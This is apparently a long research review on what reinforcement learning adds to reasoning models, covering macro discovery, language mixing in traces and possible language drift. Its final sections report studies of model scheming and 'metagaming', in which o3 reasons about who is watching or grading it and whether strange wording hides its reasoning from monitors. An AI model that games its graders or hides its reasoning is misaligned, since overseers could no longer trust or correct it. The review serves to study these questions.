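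Models pretrained with a high weight found macros earlier and used them more, while models pretrained with a low weight never found them reliably. To test whether the number of contractions or the runs made the difference, the team generated chains with about as many contractions as those with a weight of 2, but with the contractions more scattered. A model pretrained on these chains did about as badly as one pretrained with a weight of 1.

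The training data therefore had to include several contractions carried out in a row, not just many examples of each rule. It did not have to include merged steps or chains directed toward a goal. Similarly, a mathematics student can learn something from a book of worked derivations that a list of the same rules does not teach, even if the book never mentions the shortcut the student later finds.

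### Shortcuts in logic circuits

The letters in the rewriting game have no meaning, so each macro is a fixed string, and the model might have memorised the strings that earned rewards. To rule this out, the team ran a second experiment in which Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, had to simplify logic circuits.

A circuit is a list of gates, each of which computes a true-or-false value from others. The "exclusive or" gate, written ⊕, gives true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. B ⊕ B is therefore always false, and A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) always equals A. An ordinary solution removes one gate per line, first replacing B ⊕ B with false and then replacing A ⊕ false with A. A macro replaces A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) with A in one line.

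Qwen had almost certainly read about logic in pretraining, so the team replaced the gate names with meaningless symbols. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model what each symbol did and how to remove one gate at a time, without showing it any of the macros they planned to look for. During reinforcement learning, the model had 128 tokens per solution and received a reward for a correct final answer.

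The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit the limit but rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, with only 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27 of the 40 circuits that were one line over the limit, 20 that were two lines over, six that were three lines over and four that were four lines over. The team checked every line of these solutions with exact logic, which fills the gap left by the rewriting game. No solution depended on an invalid step, and every solution used at least one macro.

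Variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model could not have memorised strings. Training had required two macros, and the model used them correctly in all 42 test circuits where they applied. In seven of nine circuits, it also correctly used another macro, one that turns "X or (Y ⊕ Y)" into X, which training had never required.

The model never used absorption, which turns "(X and Y) or X" into X, although it could have done so in eleven circuits. Unlike absorption, the macros it did use all remove a part of the circuit whose value never changes. Absorption is a standard law in logic textbooks, so if reinforcement learning had mainly brought back simplifications that Qwen had seen in pretraining, absorption should have been among the easiest to recover. It seems more likely that the model extended a shortcut it had practised, but only to a closely related one.

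### An experiment that found only selection

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) also controlled which methods a model knew, and saw no new ones appear. They used a small Qwen model and arithmetic with only the numbers 0 to 10, where counting returns to 0 after 10. They renamed the numbers in every problem so that the model couldn't rely on the arithmetic it already knew.

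Half the problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, while the other half gave the result and asked for the starting number. Suppose that, in arithmetic modulo 11, adding 3 to an unknown number and then adding 1 gives 3. A model that works backward subtracts 1 to get 2, then subtracts 3 to get −1, which wraps around to 10. A model that works forward calls the unknown number x, follows the steps to get x + 4 = 3, and solves the equation. Working forward suits problems that give the starting number, and working backward suits the others.

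The team fine-tuned some copies of the model on forward solutions only, some on backward solutions only, and some on a random mixture of both. Each kind scored about 80% on problems of two to five steps. The team then trained the copies with reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps. Those that had learned both methods reached 96%, and learned which method suited which problem in only about 40 training steps. The forward-only copies stopped at 58% and the backward-only copies at 51%.

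The copies with one method got better at using it. Backward-only copies improved from 39% to 96% on problems that asked for the starting number. But they never learned to follow the steps in order, and on the other type of problem they stayed at about 12%, hardly better than the 9% they would get by guessing among 11 numbers.

The team also tried problems with several parts, where each answer is needed for the next part. Copies that had seen two-part examples in fine-tuning learned to solve problems with three to five parts. Copies that had seen only single problems did not improve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning selects and improves methods a model already has, and combines them only if the model learned how to do so in earlier training.

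### Why the two experiments disagree

The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. Krishnamurthy and colleagues sorted solutions into forward and backward, so they would probably still have classed a forward solution that merged two steps as forward, while Abdulsalam and colleagues would have counted the merged step as a discovery. Inventing backward reasoning from scratch would also be a much bigger achievement than merging two steps, and the rewriting game never required anything comparable.

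The rewriting game also put more pressure on the model to find shortcuts, since two-fifths of its training problems had no room for an ordinary solution. In the arithmetic experiment, copies that knew both methods could get nearly everything right without inventing anything. But weaker pressure doesn't explain why the other copies found nothing new, because they failed about half their problems.

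Those copies may not have trained for long enough or changed enough. Their reinforcement learning lasted 500 to 1,000 steps, and macros in the rewriting game only began to spread after about 5,000, though steps in the two experiments are not strictly comparable. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Their penalty for moving away from the starting model was 50 times as strong, with β at 0.05 instead of 0.001. They tested doubling the penalty but not reducing it.

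Fine-tuning may also have narrowed the model's behaviour. The model had learned from 2,048 solutions in a rigid format and may afterwards have written almost nothing else, leaving no unusual attempts for the reward to reinforce. Running the arithmetic experiment for longer, with a weaker penalty and a tight length limit, would help show which of these differences matters.

### From single steps to long chains

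The failure on problems with several parts seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' argument that small improvements in single steps add up to new abilities on long problems. They tested this with four invented systems of algebra. In one, the model combines two groups of three letters by adding the alphabet positions of corresponding letters, counting A as 0, so that ACZ and BBC make BDB. The models practised only single operations like this one, then took a test of 800 problems that each needed two to five operations.

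The team selected the test problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training. After training, the models solved 22.6% of these at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on that group was about 60%. The success rate on a whole problem closely followed the product of the success rates on its steps. This supports the multiplication argument, although 128 failures show only that the original chance of success was probably below 2.3%. Some Llama and Gemma models also got worse at single operations they had been good at.

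*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that practice on single steps is not enough for problems that combine different operations. The models edited data structures such as lists. A single-step problem might be to insert 4 into [1, 2, 3], while a longer one might then require deleting the first item and inserting another number. Practice on single steps helped a little with long chains of insertions, but hardly at all with chains that mixed insertions and deletions. Practice on whole chains helped with both chains and single steps.

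In Wang and colleagues' problems, every step of a chain uses the same operation, so a model never has to switch skills. This may be why single-step practice worked there. Two other studies fit this explanation. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both. But *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports that models that practised whole Countdown puzzles learned to reuse partial calculations in arrangements they had not practised.

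### Problems just out of reach

Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not expand the range of problems models could solve when given many attempts, but experiments on invented tasks often find that it does. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) argue that both results are right because the problems differed in difficulty. They pretrained a small model on artificial word problems that needed two to ten arithmetic operations, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of various lengths. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

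On problems of two to ten operations, the model solved no more in 128 attempts after reinforcement learning than before. When it was trained on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which it could already solve occasionally, it improved on those and on problems of 15 to 20, which it had almost never solved. Training that started with problems far too hard for it did not produce such gains. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, so their models may have had little room to improve in this way.

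The same team also changed the story around a problem, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school, but kept the arithmetic the same. If the new kind of story made up none of the pretraining text, or only 0.1%, the model could not learn to solve such problems through reinforcement learning. At 1%, it could, even though those pretraining examples included only the simplest arithmetic.

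### Longer training

*ProRL* (Mingjie Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the paper researchers most often cite as evidence that reinforcement learning needs more time. As Abdulsalam and colleagues summarise it, prolonged training let the model solve some problems that the base model had failed even with extensive sampling. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) adds that the gains continued on some difficult programming problems and unfamiliar tasks but levelled off on others.

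Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this uneven pattern in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They pretrained an image classifier on images from some common and some rare classes, then used reinforcement learning to improve it. Training on the rare classes at first increased the number of images the classifier could get right in several tries, but with further training it began to forget the common classes and the number fell. They think language models behave similarly. On unfamiliar tasks, a model has little to forget, so long training extends what it can do. In mathematics, where it already does well, losses on easier problems can hide gains on harder ones.

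In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on chess games between human players, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened many wrong moves that the model already favoured. With 16 attempts at each puzzle, the larger models solved few or no more puzzles than they had before reinforcement learning.

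A move with a 4% probability is hardly a discovery, since the model would play it once in 25 tries. The models' search also changed less than one would expect from their scores. They learned to consider more candidate moves but not to look further ahead.

A model may learn a better procedure but not use it on unfamiliar problems. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), reinforcement learning taught a model to derive the answers to equations about strings of letters. On a different kind of equation, the model went back to trying possible answers one by one until the researchers added another type of equation to its training. In Nagar and Tan's *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), small models trained to play noughts and crosses well chose matching moves on rotated or mirrored boards only a little more than half the time, whereas a player who understood the position would almost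 always do so.

### A model that sets its own problems

In all these experiments, people decided what the model would practise. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) left most of that choice to the model. The model writes a short Python program and chooses an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one, the input is 3, and the output is 7. The model can then practise on three kinds of problem, with Python checking its answers. It can predict the output from the program and the input, look for an input that gives 7, or work out the program from several pairs of inputs and outputs.

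The same model earns a reward for setting useful problems. The reward for each problem is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts in which the model solves it, but a problem it always or never solves earns nothing. A problem it solves one time in four therefore earns 0.75. This encourages the model to set problems it can only just solve, which is also where Zhang, Neubig and Yue found the largest gains. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it.

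Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already specialised in code. Its average on six mathematics tests rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it practised only on programming problems it had written itself. Its overall average for mathematics and code was 50.4%, compared with 48.6% for the best comparable model trained on 57,000 problems chosen by people. But that model started from Qwen's general base model. When Zhao and colleagues started from the same base model, theirs averaged 46.8%, slightly below the model trained on problems chosen by people.

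The "zero" in the title refers to practice problems, but the method still relies on a good deal of human work. The base model had learned from human text and code. People designed Python and wrote the software that checks answers by running the programs. The researchers also chose the three kinds of problem, wrote the prompts and set the answer format. Gains depended heavily on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B improved by only 3.2 percentage points overall, compared with 10.2 for the Qwen code model of similar size.

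Some of the behaviour that appeared in training may also have a human source. For example, when the model wrote a program, it often added comments that set out a step-by-step plan. Zhao and colleagues describe this as emerging naturally, but programmers write such comments all the time, and the base model was trained on a lot of their code.

The checker is a small part of the design, but an important one. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes collapse as the normal outcome when a model trains on its own problems without control over what enters the training set, or without a reward tied to something outside the model. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), a model may also keep setting problems that look different but exercise the same skills. Python can't detect this because it checks only whether an answer is right, not whether the problem was worth setting.

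### What "new" means in these studies

The macro that turns qiq into a is new in a fairly strong sense. It was not in the pretraining text, and the pretrained model could not solve, in any practical number of attempts, the problems that most needed such shortcuts. But reinforcement learning built the macro by combining two rules the model had learned in pretraining, where it had also practiced applying contractions one after another.

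People also condense long methods into shortcuts. The quadratic formula condenses the method of completing the square, so a student who knows it can skip the intermediate steps. Somebody derived the formula from existing algebra, and we still call it a discovery. Most students learn it from a teacher, but the model found its macros by practice. They resemble a shortcut that a pupil works out alone, using materials and a standard that came from other people.

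These results contradict the selection account if it is about whole procedures, though the account still holds for the rules inside them. The results are also far more modest than what Silver and Sutton hope for. The clearest inventions in these experiments merge a few known steps, and the backward-only copies never learned to work forward. The experiments show that reinforcement learning can build procedures, but not how large those procedures can become, because the models were small, their worlds were artificial, and most of the runs were short.

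## Why reasoning models mix languages

Any reader can notice a change of language, but merged steps like those in the rewriting game are hard to identify in a commercial model's traces. This is partly why R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese became the best-known visible effect of reinforcement learning on reasoning.

*DeepSeek-R1* attributes the mixing to the base model, which was trained on text in several languages, mainly English and Chinese. While training the later R1, the developers noticed the most mixing when the practice problems came in more than one language. The base model's training text explains why R1-Zero's second language was Chinese rather than another language, but it doesn't explain why a model would change language halfway through a solution.

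R1-Zero may also mix languages less than its reputation suggests. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) gave several models 500 competition-style problems in Chinese and in English. On the Chinese versions, R1-Zero switched language in 10.9% of its answers and R1 in 27.1%, although DeepSeek had trained R1 to avoid switching. R1-Zero stayed in the other language longer, though, and wrote 0.82% of its tokens in it, compared with 0.38% for R1. Neither model switched on the English versions. The team always used each model's most likely next token, which may have hidden some of R1-Zero's switches.

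### A reward for staying in one language

During reinforcement learning, R1's developers added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the trace that are in the target language. A trace of 1,000 words with 100 in the wrong language adds 0.9 to the rest of the reward. If a correct answer is worth 1 point, a correct answer with that trace earns 1.9, while a wrong answer with a trace entirely in the target language earns 1.

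Within a group of attempts, though, a small difference in language can have a large effect. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are correct, seven entirely in English and one with a tenth of its words in Chinese. Without the language reward, the model would learn nothing from this group. With it, the mixed attempt gets an advantage of about −2.65 and the others get about +0.38 each, the same as if only the mixed attempt had been wrong.

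The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, compares a 7-billion-parameter model trained with this reward to one trained without it. The traces became steadily less consistent over about 5,000 steps without the reward, but stayed consistent and were easier to read with it. Mathematics scores were comparable, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. The supplement plots these results without giving exact scores. The consistency axis starts at 0.86, so even the model trained without the reward seems to have stayed mostly in one language.

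Li and colleagues, among others, cite DeepSeek's result as a sign that mixing languages helps reasoning. The result is weak support because the small loss in performance was in coding, and most of the claims about mixing concern mathematics.

### What three explanations predict

Mixing languages might help the model compute. In that case, mixed attempts should be correct more often than unmixed attempts at the same problem. A model confined to one language should also do worse, even after plenty of training in that language.

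Language mixing might instead persist because the reward depends only on the answer and doesn't penalize mixing. If so, most switches should not affect the answer, and a modest reward for language consistency should remove them with little loss of accuracy.

The model might instead be copying bilingual people, who often switch languages in conversation. Linguists call this code-switching. A model that learned it from human text should already do it before reinforcement learning. It should also switch for the same reasons people do, and between languages that people combine.

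These explanations are compatible. A habit could come from human text, survive because nobody penalised it, and spread because it sometimes helped.

### A run in which mixing took over

Li and colleagues had copies of a small model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run, answer mathematics problems written in English. They propose that language mixing spreads when mixed-language attempts score above their group's average, because training then reinforces the language switches along with everything else in those attempts.

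| Training step | Share of answers that mixed languages | Average score, mixed answers | Average score, unmixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 66% | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 600 | 58% | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 800 | 73% | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 1,200 | 86% | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.69 | None left |

Mixed answers did clearly better up to step 800 but slightly worse at step 1,200, which contradicts the team's statement that they consistently did better. The numbers are consistent with a sample of 128 answers at each step. If that was the sample size, 11 of 18 unmixed answers were correct at step 1,200, compared with 61 of 110 mixed answers, and the difference could easily be chance.

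Switching languages may not have caused the higher scores. Longer attempts have more chances to contain a switch, and they may be correct more often just because they are longer.

Selection alone would also have produced much less mixing than the run did. About 34% of the correct answers were mixed at step 0, and selection would have kept mixing near that figure, though only roughly, because it acts on each problem separately. In the actual run, mixing reached 100%. One possible reason is the effect described in *Wrong the Same Way*, where a habit rewarded on many problems spreads further than selection alone allows. Chance may also have contributed, since this was a single run.

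The run started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to imitate R1's output and mixed languages in a quarter of its answers. The experiment therefore shows reinforcement learning amplifying a habit that the model may have copied from R1, but it can't show how mixing begins.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

Comparing models from successive stages of training gives a better idea of where the habit starts. On Li and colleagues' Chinese problems, the base model Qwen2.5-32B switched language in 14.8% of its answers. The version that Alibaba had fine-tuned on chosen responses and human preferences switched in 8.8%. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model trained with verifiable rewards, switched in 77.4%. The later QwQ-32B switched in only 29.2%, perhaps because its developers had added a consistency reward.

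Language mixing was present in the base model, declined when the model imitated tidy answers, and then increased greatly. Li and colleagues call their conclusion about reinforcement learning preliminary because these models also differ in other parts of their training. Even QwQ-32B-Preview wrote only 4.3% of its tokens in the other language, typically a few English words or phrases in a Chinese answer. On the English problems, it switched languages in only 0.6% of its answers.

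In some experiments, reinforcement learning replaces the language of the trace altogether. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that when a small Llama model was trained this way on school arithmetic in Ukrainian, its reasoning drifted towards the language that had dominated its pretraining. In *Beyond English-Centric Training*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on German problems. The model no longer reasoned in German, yet it solved 80.5% of a set of German school problems, compared with 57.5% when it was trained instead to imitate German solutions.

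Imitation can also spread language mixing if the examples contain it or come mostly from a few languages. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, compared three models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 with the models they started from. All three mixed languages more after this training, although none had undergone reinforcement learning with R1's rewards.

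### Hard problems, and traces that go in circles

Wang and colleagues measured mixing by identifying the language of every line in a trace and calculating the entropy of the languages' shares. The entropy is zero if every line is in the same language and rises as the lines divide more evenly among several. They used exam questions in 15 languages and logic puzzles about two to eight islanders, each of whom always lies or always tells the truth.

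Language mixing generally rose with difficulty. For one large model, average entropy was 0.11 on elementary, 0.32 on high school and 0.39 on college mathematics. Science and mathematics questions also produced more mixing than history or philosophy questions, even where the model's accuracy was similar. Reasoning traces stayed mostly in the user's language when that was English or Chinese, but questions in Arabic, French, Hindi or Japanese often led to reasoning partly in English, Chinese or both.

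The final answers mostly stayed in the user's language. Wang and colleagues think this is because developers train models on the quality of the answer without constraining the reasoning. That supports the view that training does not penalize mixing. Some small models are exceptions. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested two of them by requesting answers in a given language while allowing them to reason in any language. On the hardest problems, one model answered in the requested language less than 90% of the time for six of eight languages, and the other fell below 90% for seven. Ordinary models without long reasoning did not show this problem.

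Large commercial models also mix scripts, though rarely. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage, found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens from GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's February 2026 coding model, were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. OpenAI published these figures in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card. They don't include switches between languages that share the Latin alphabet, such as English and French.

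Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, but were more common when the reasoning had deteriorated into repetitive loops. Li and colleagues similarly found that QwQ-32B-Preview sometimes switched languages completely after getting stuck, and usually failed anyway. Some mixing on hard problems may therefore be a result of getting stuck rather than a way to make progress. OpenAI doesn't say why the rate rose, and a single percentage doesn't show how much of the mixing was useful substitution and how much occurred in loops.

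### The cost of using one language

In the most direct test of whether mixing languages helps, Li and colleagues blocked every English word while QwQ-32B-Preview solved the Chinese versions of the 500 problems. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. However, the model did better when confined to Chinese on 118 questions from the Chinese university entrance exam. The team suggests that its training data probably covered such questions mainly in Chinese, and that it switched to English out of a habit that usually helped but hurt its performance here.

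They also changed individual language switches, blocking some that the model was about to make and forcing others where it might or might not have switched. Of the 2,670 cases they collected on the entrance exam questions, about 76% made no difference to whether the answer was correct, 14% helped and 10% hurt. This is close to what one would expect if training did not penalize switching and switching helped slightly overall. The team then trained a small classifier to allow the helpful switches and block the harmful ones. This raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the 500 problems and 2.9 on the exam questions, although the gains varied considerably between test samples.

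Blocking words is crude, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because it may disrupt the model in other ways. *LANG* (2026) reports that instructing a small Qwen model to keep to the language of the question raised consistency from 23.3% to 85.1%, but accuracy dropped by 11.3%. Both methods made the model reason in a way it had not practised.

Training models to reason in other languages considerably narrows the performance gap with reasoning in English. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters on problems in 11 languages. They gave some versions a bonus for reasoning in English and others a bonus for reasoning in the language of the problem. On the languages used in training, the versions that reasoned in English scored only 1.3 to 4.1 points higher on average, depending on the model. The gap was largest for Bengali,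 Telugu and Swahili and much smaller for French, Chinese, Japanese and German. The team could use the native-language bonus only where a model already reasoned in that language at least 2.5% of the time, since otherwise there would have been too little native-language reasoning to reinforce.

Dobler and colleagues compared languages with each other and did not compare mixed reasoning with unmixed, but their results suggest that much of the benefit comes from reaching a language the model handles well. Wang and colleagues found the same when they restricted reasoning traces to particular scripts. Reasoning in the Latin alphabet raised accuracy on Hindi puzzles by between 44% and 115%, and allowing both Latin and Chinese script did no better than allowing just one. If alternating between languages were itself useful, allowing both scripts should have produced higher accuracy.

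Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *x1*, offer a little evidence that alternating between languages helps. They fine-tuned models to choose a reasoning language for each problem, training them on whichever of their own attempts had given the better answer. To study mixing separately, they looked at problems where the main language had not changed and calculated a net benefit, which is the share of problems that only the new model solved minus the share that only the original solved. On translated competition problems, the net benefit was 0.85% where the new model mixed more than the original and 0.11% where it mixed less. On school problems, the figures barely differed, at 0.26% and 0.21%. The gains are tiny, and their link to mixing is only a correlation.

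Ye and colleagues also found that changing the reasoning language helped less on school mathematics as models grew from 4 to 32 billion parameters, because the larger models did almost equally well in every language. The benefit remained on questions about particular cultures. A large model should therefore have less to gain from switching languages in mathematics, which makes it harder to explain GPT-5.3-Codex's higher rate of switching as an aid to computation.

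Where developers don't check the language carefully, mixing tends to return. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a training method that rewarded traces for being in the user's language, as judged by a coarse detector, and for good reasoning, as judged by a stronger model. The resulting traces contained enough of the right language to pass the detector, but also plenty of Chinese and English. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a small model whose language consistency fell to zero when only accuracy was rewarded, then recovered when a language reward was added, without reducing accuracy.

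### How bilingual people switch

People switch languages partly for social reasons, such as showing that they belong to a group, which don't apply to a model working alone on a problem. They also switch to quote somebody exactly, to repeat a point for clarity, or because they know the subject better in another language. Lin and Jurgens (*Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, 2026) looked for these uses in about 7,000 traces from 15 models in 18 languages. The models often quoted the question in its original language and reasoned about it in another, or translated it into a language they handled better.

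QwQ-32B-Preview's short switches also look like ones a person might make. In a Chinese solution, it wrote the English word "undefined" for division by zero, where one common Chinese equivalent can also mean "meaningless". The English word takes one token, while the Chinese alternatives take two. The model also used English names for theorems and methods, as a student who learned them from an English textbook might.

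Other combinations have no obvious human model. Lin and Jurgens found that questions in Arabic, Hindi and Thai often led to traces mainly in Chinese, with some of the user's language mixed in. Few people mix Chinese with these languages, so it is more likely that the models fell back on Chinese because they had learned a great deal from Chinese text. Li and colleagues add that code-switching is much more common in speech than in writing, so a model has relatively few written examples to copy.

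Frequent switching wasn't associated with better answers in Lin and Jurgens's data. Reasoning traces were correct more often when the switched words had the right meaning, but less often when the switching read more fluently. A model good at imitating bilingual conversation would presumably switch fluently, so the rewards don't seem to have favoured that skill.

The evidence best fits a combination of imitation and reinforcement learning. Models learned the languages, and some of the habit of mixing them, from human text. Training on tidy answers suppressed the habit, and reinforcement learning let it return because the reward ignored language. On some problems, switching let a model use a language it was stronger in and so earn more reward, which could make the habit spread well beyond the cases where it helped.

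### Mixed languages are still human languages

All three explanations are compatible with a model still thinking in ways it learned from people. A student in Shanghai who writes "Pythagorean identity" in the middle of a Chinese solution is still using trigonometry learned from other people. If QwQ-32B-Preview does the same, it switches languages for part of the reasoning, but the words and the method still come from people, and a reader who knows both languages can follow every step.

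Even a mixture of languages that no community speaks is weak evidence that a model has departed from human ways of reasoning. One of Wang and colleagues' models answered Arabic puzzles with traces in Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese. Very few people could read such a trace unaided, but the reasoning might look quite ordinary if it were translated into a single language. A model could also write flawless English, with a perfect score for language consistency, while using a method that no person had written down, just as the merged steps in the logic circuits were new to the model that wrote them.

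To tell whether a trace has moved away from human language, we have to check whether its words still have their usual meanings. Translation would not help a reader understand the mistyped Chinese characters in DeepSeek V3.2's traces, or an English word that a model has come to use in a different sense.

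## Do reasoning traces drift away from human language?

Reinforcement learning can produce a language that no person has ever spoken. Researchers showed this years before the first reasoning models, with small networks trained without any human text. In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) gave groups of simulated agents goals and let them send one another symbols that had no meaning at first. The agents turned these symbols into a simple code with its own vocabulary and syntax. When they couldn't send symbols, they pointed or guided one another instead.

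Other codes of this kind are less like human languages. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017) describes a game in which one agent questions another about an object. With 64 symbols each, the agents got every training case right but only 25.6% of new cases. They hadn't learned to combine a symbol for one property with a symbol for another, as English speakers do with "red" and "square". They did so only under much tighter limits, including a four-symbol vocabulary for one agent, and then got 74.4% of new cases right.

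*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) started from human language instead, which is closer to how reasoning models are trained. A speaker agent first learned to describe pictures by training on human captions, then earned rewards when a listener agent identified the picture it was describing. The speaker was meant to learn how to speak from the captions and only what to say from the rewards. Some words still changed meaning during the reward training. This is language drift, the gradual departure of a model's wording or word meanings from ordinary human usage.

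In that game, a new meaning had to work for both the speaker and the listener, whereas a reasoning trace is read only by the network that wrote it. But a large language model starts with a far better command of human language than those small agents had.

### The strange words in o3's traces

The best-known case of possible drift in a commercial product is o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. Its traces contain words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage" where they make little sense. Schoen and colleagues published many examples in a 2025 study of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) reprints one that reads "But vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade."

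Schoen and colleagues compared how often words appear in o3's traces and in ordinary web text. "Marinade" was 8,344 times as common in the traces from science questions, and 6,943 times as common in those from tests of whether o3 behaves as its developers intend. Such ratios can exaggerate the importance of a rare word, but if "marinade" made up one word in a million of ordinary text, it would make up about one in 120 words in o3's traces from the science questions.

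These figures also count against the idea that o3 writes strangely to hide its reasoning. As 1a3orn points out, a model hiding its reasoning should do so most on the tests where someone is likely to be checking its behaviour, but "marinade" was more common on the science questions.

An ordinary word that has changed its meaning is harder to spot. OpenAI published examples in March 2026, in an analysis by Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of copies of o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They were studying what they call metagaming, which is a model's reasoning about how someone outside a task might be scoring or monitoring it. Early copies rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later copies used them more, and increasingly to mean whatever was overseeing or grading the model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read many traces to find these words,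 whereas a simple word count is enough to find "illusions".

The model also used "Redwood", from the name of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with safety or testing. On the five tests the researchers examined most closely, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". The researchers chose those tests for technical reasons, so the word may be less common elsewhere.

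These changes are fairly mild. A reader can guess who the "watchers" are, and British English speakers similarly turned the company name Hoover into a word for any vacuum cleaner. Even some of the stranger words make sense in context. One o3 trace from before safety training expresses concern that the model's use of code was "parted of conversation" and that somebody could "inspect vantage of conversation". "Parted" seems to mean "part", and "vantage" a view or record.

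The most alarming examples of o3's writing, its long repetitions of words such as "disclaim" and "illusions", may come more from OpenAI's safety training than from the reward for correct answers. The repetitions are much less common in traces from before safety training, which included supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces. But the public has seen only a few of those earlier traces, and it isn't clear why fine-tuning would have this effect.

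### What the strange words might do

1a3orn lists six possible causes of strange wording, several of which could operate in the same model, and suggests how to tell them apart.

| Possible cause | What we should then find |
|---|---|
| The new wording is a better language for solving problems | Removing it does a lot of harm, and its word frequencies follow the same pattern as in human languages |
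| It is a useless by-product of successful attempts | Removing it does little or no harm |
| It helps the model break out of repetitive thinking | It comes in long runs, and removing it does some harm |
| The model is hiding its reasoning | It is most common where somebody may be checking |
| The wording changes at random | A penalty for strange wording costs nothing |
| Two learned habits interfere with each other | It appears mainly on unusual questions and doesn't increase much during training |

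The by-product explanation is possible because reinforcement learning gives every token in a successful attempt the same credit. If a pointless repetition happens to follow good reasoning several times, the model may learn to produce the two together. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins some important games in red socks and then keeps wearing them.

In the discussion below 1a3orn's post, Schoen quotes a report from Meta on one of its coding models, which fits this explanation and shows that the problem isn't confined to OpenAI. According to the report, gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes rarer early in reinforcement learning. It can increase later, when some successful attempts happen to contain it, especially in long software tasks.

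One of o3's traces illustrates the third explanation. After repeating "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, the model wrote "Ok I'm going insane", then "Let's step back", and returned to the problem. A stuck model can only write more tokens, and a few hundred meaningless ones would at least separate its next attempt from the reasoning that wasn't working. But the trace would look much the same if the model had fallen into a loop and eventually escaped, so we can't tell from it whether the repetition helped.

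Words may also help a model even if their meanings don't matter, as with the rows of dots that let a small model do more calculation. Arun Jose, who was finishing a study of illegible traces when 1a3orn's post appeared, suggested in the same discussion that o3's strange words might work this way. Jose expected a model to do only somewhat worse without them.

### Illegible traces and a faulty server

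Jose published the study later in 2025 as *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. Jose sampled three answers from DeepSeek-R1 to each of 100 difficult science questions and had GPT-4o score the traces for illegibility. R1's traces averaged 4.30, and 29.4% scored above 7. Some contained nonsense, such as "y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one".

The study also reported that removing the illegible parts of traces reduced accuracy considerably, according to *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026). Models might be able to use text that people can't understand. But a model may also do badly because the shortened trace is unlike anything it would have written itself, and Jose acknowledged that these two explanations are hard to separate.

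R1's scores turned out to be due more to the server running it than to the model itself. DeepSeek has published R1's weights, so many companies run it for customers, and some set it up incorrectly. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran Jose's code using a different company's server. R1's average illegibility fell to 2.28, and no trace scored above 5.

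The model also gave fewer wrong answers, 28.8% instead of 40.3%. On the questions that had produced the worst traces in Jose's run, wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%. If the nonsense had been an efficient private language, R1 should not have done better without it.

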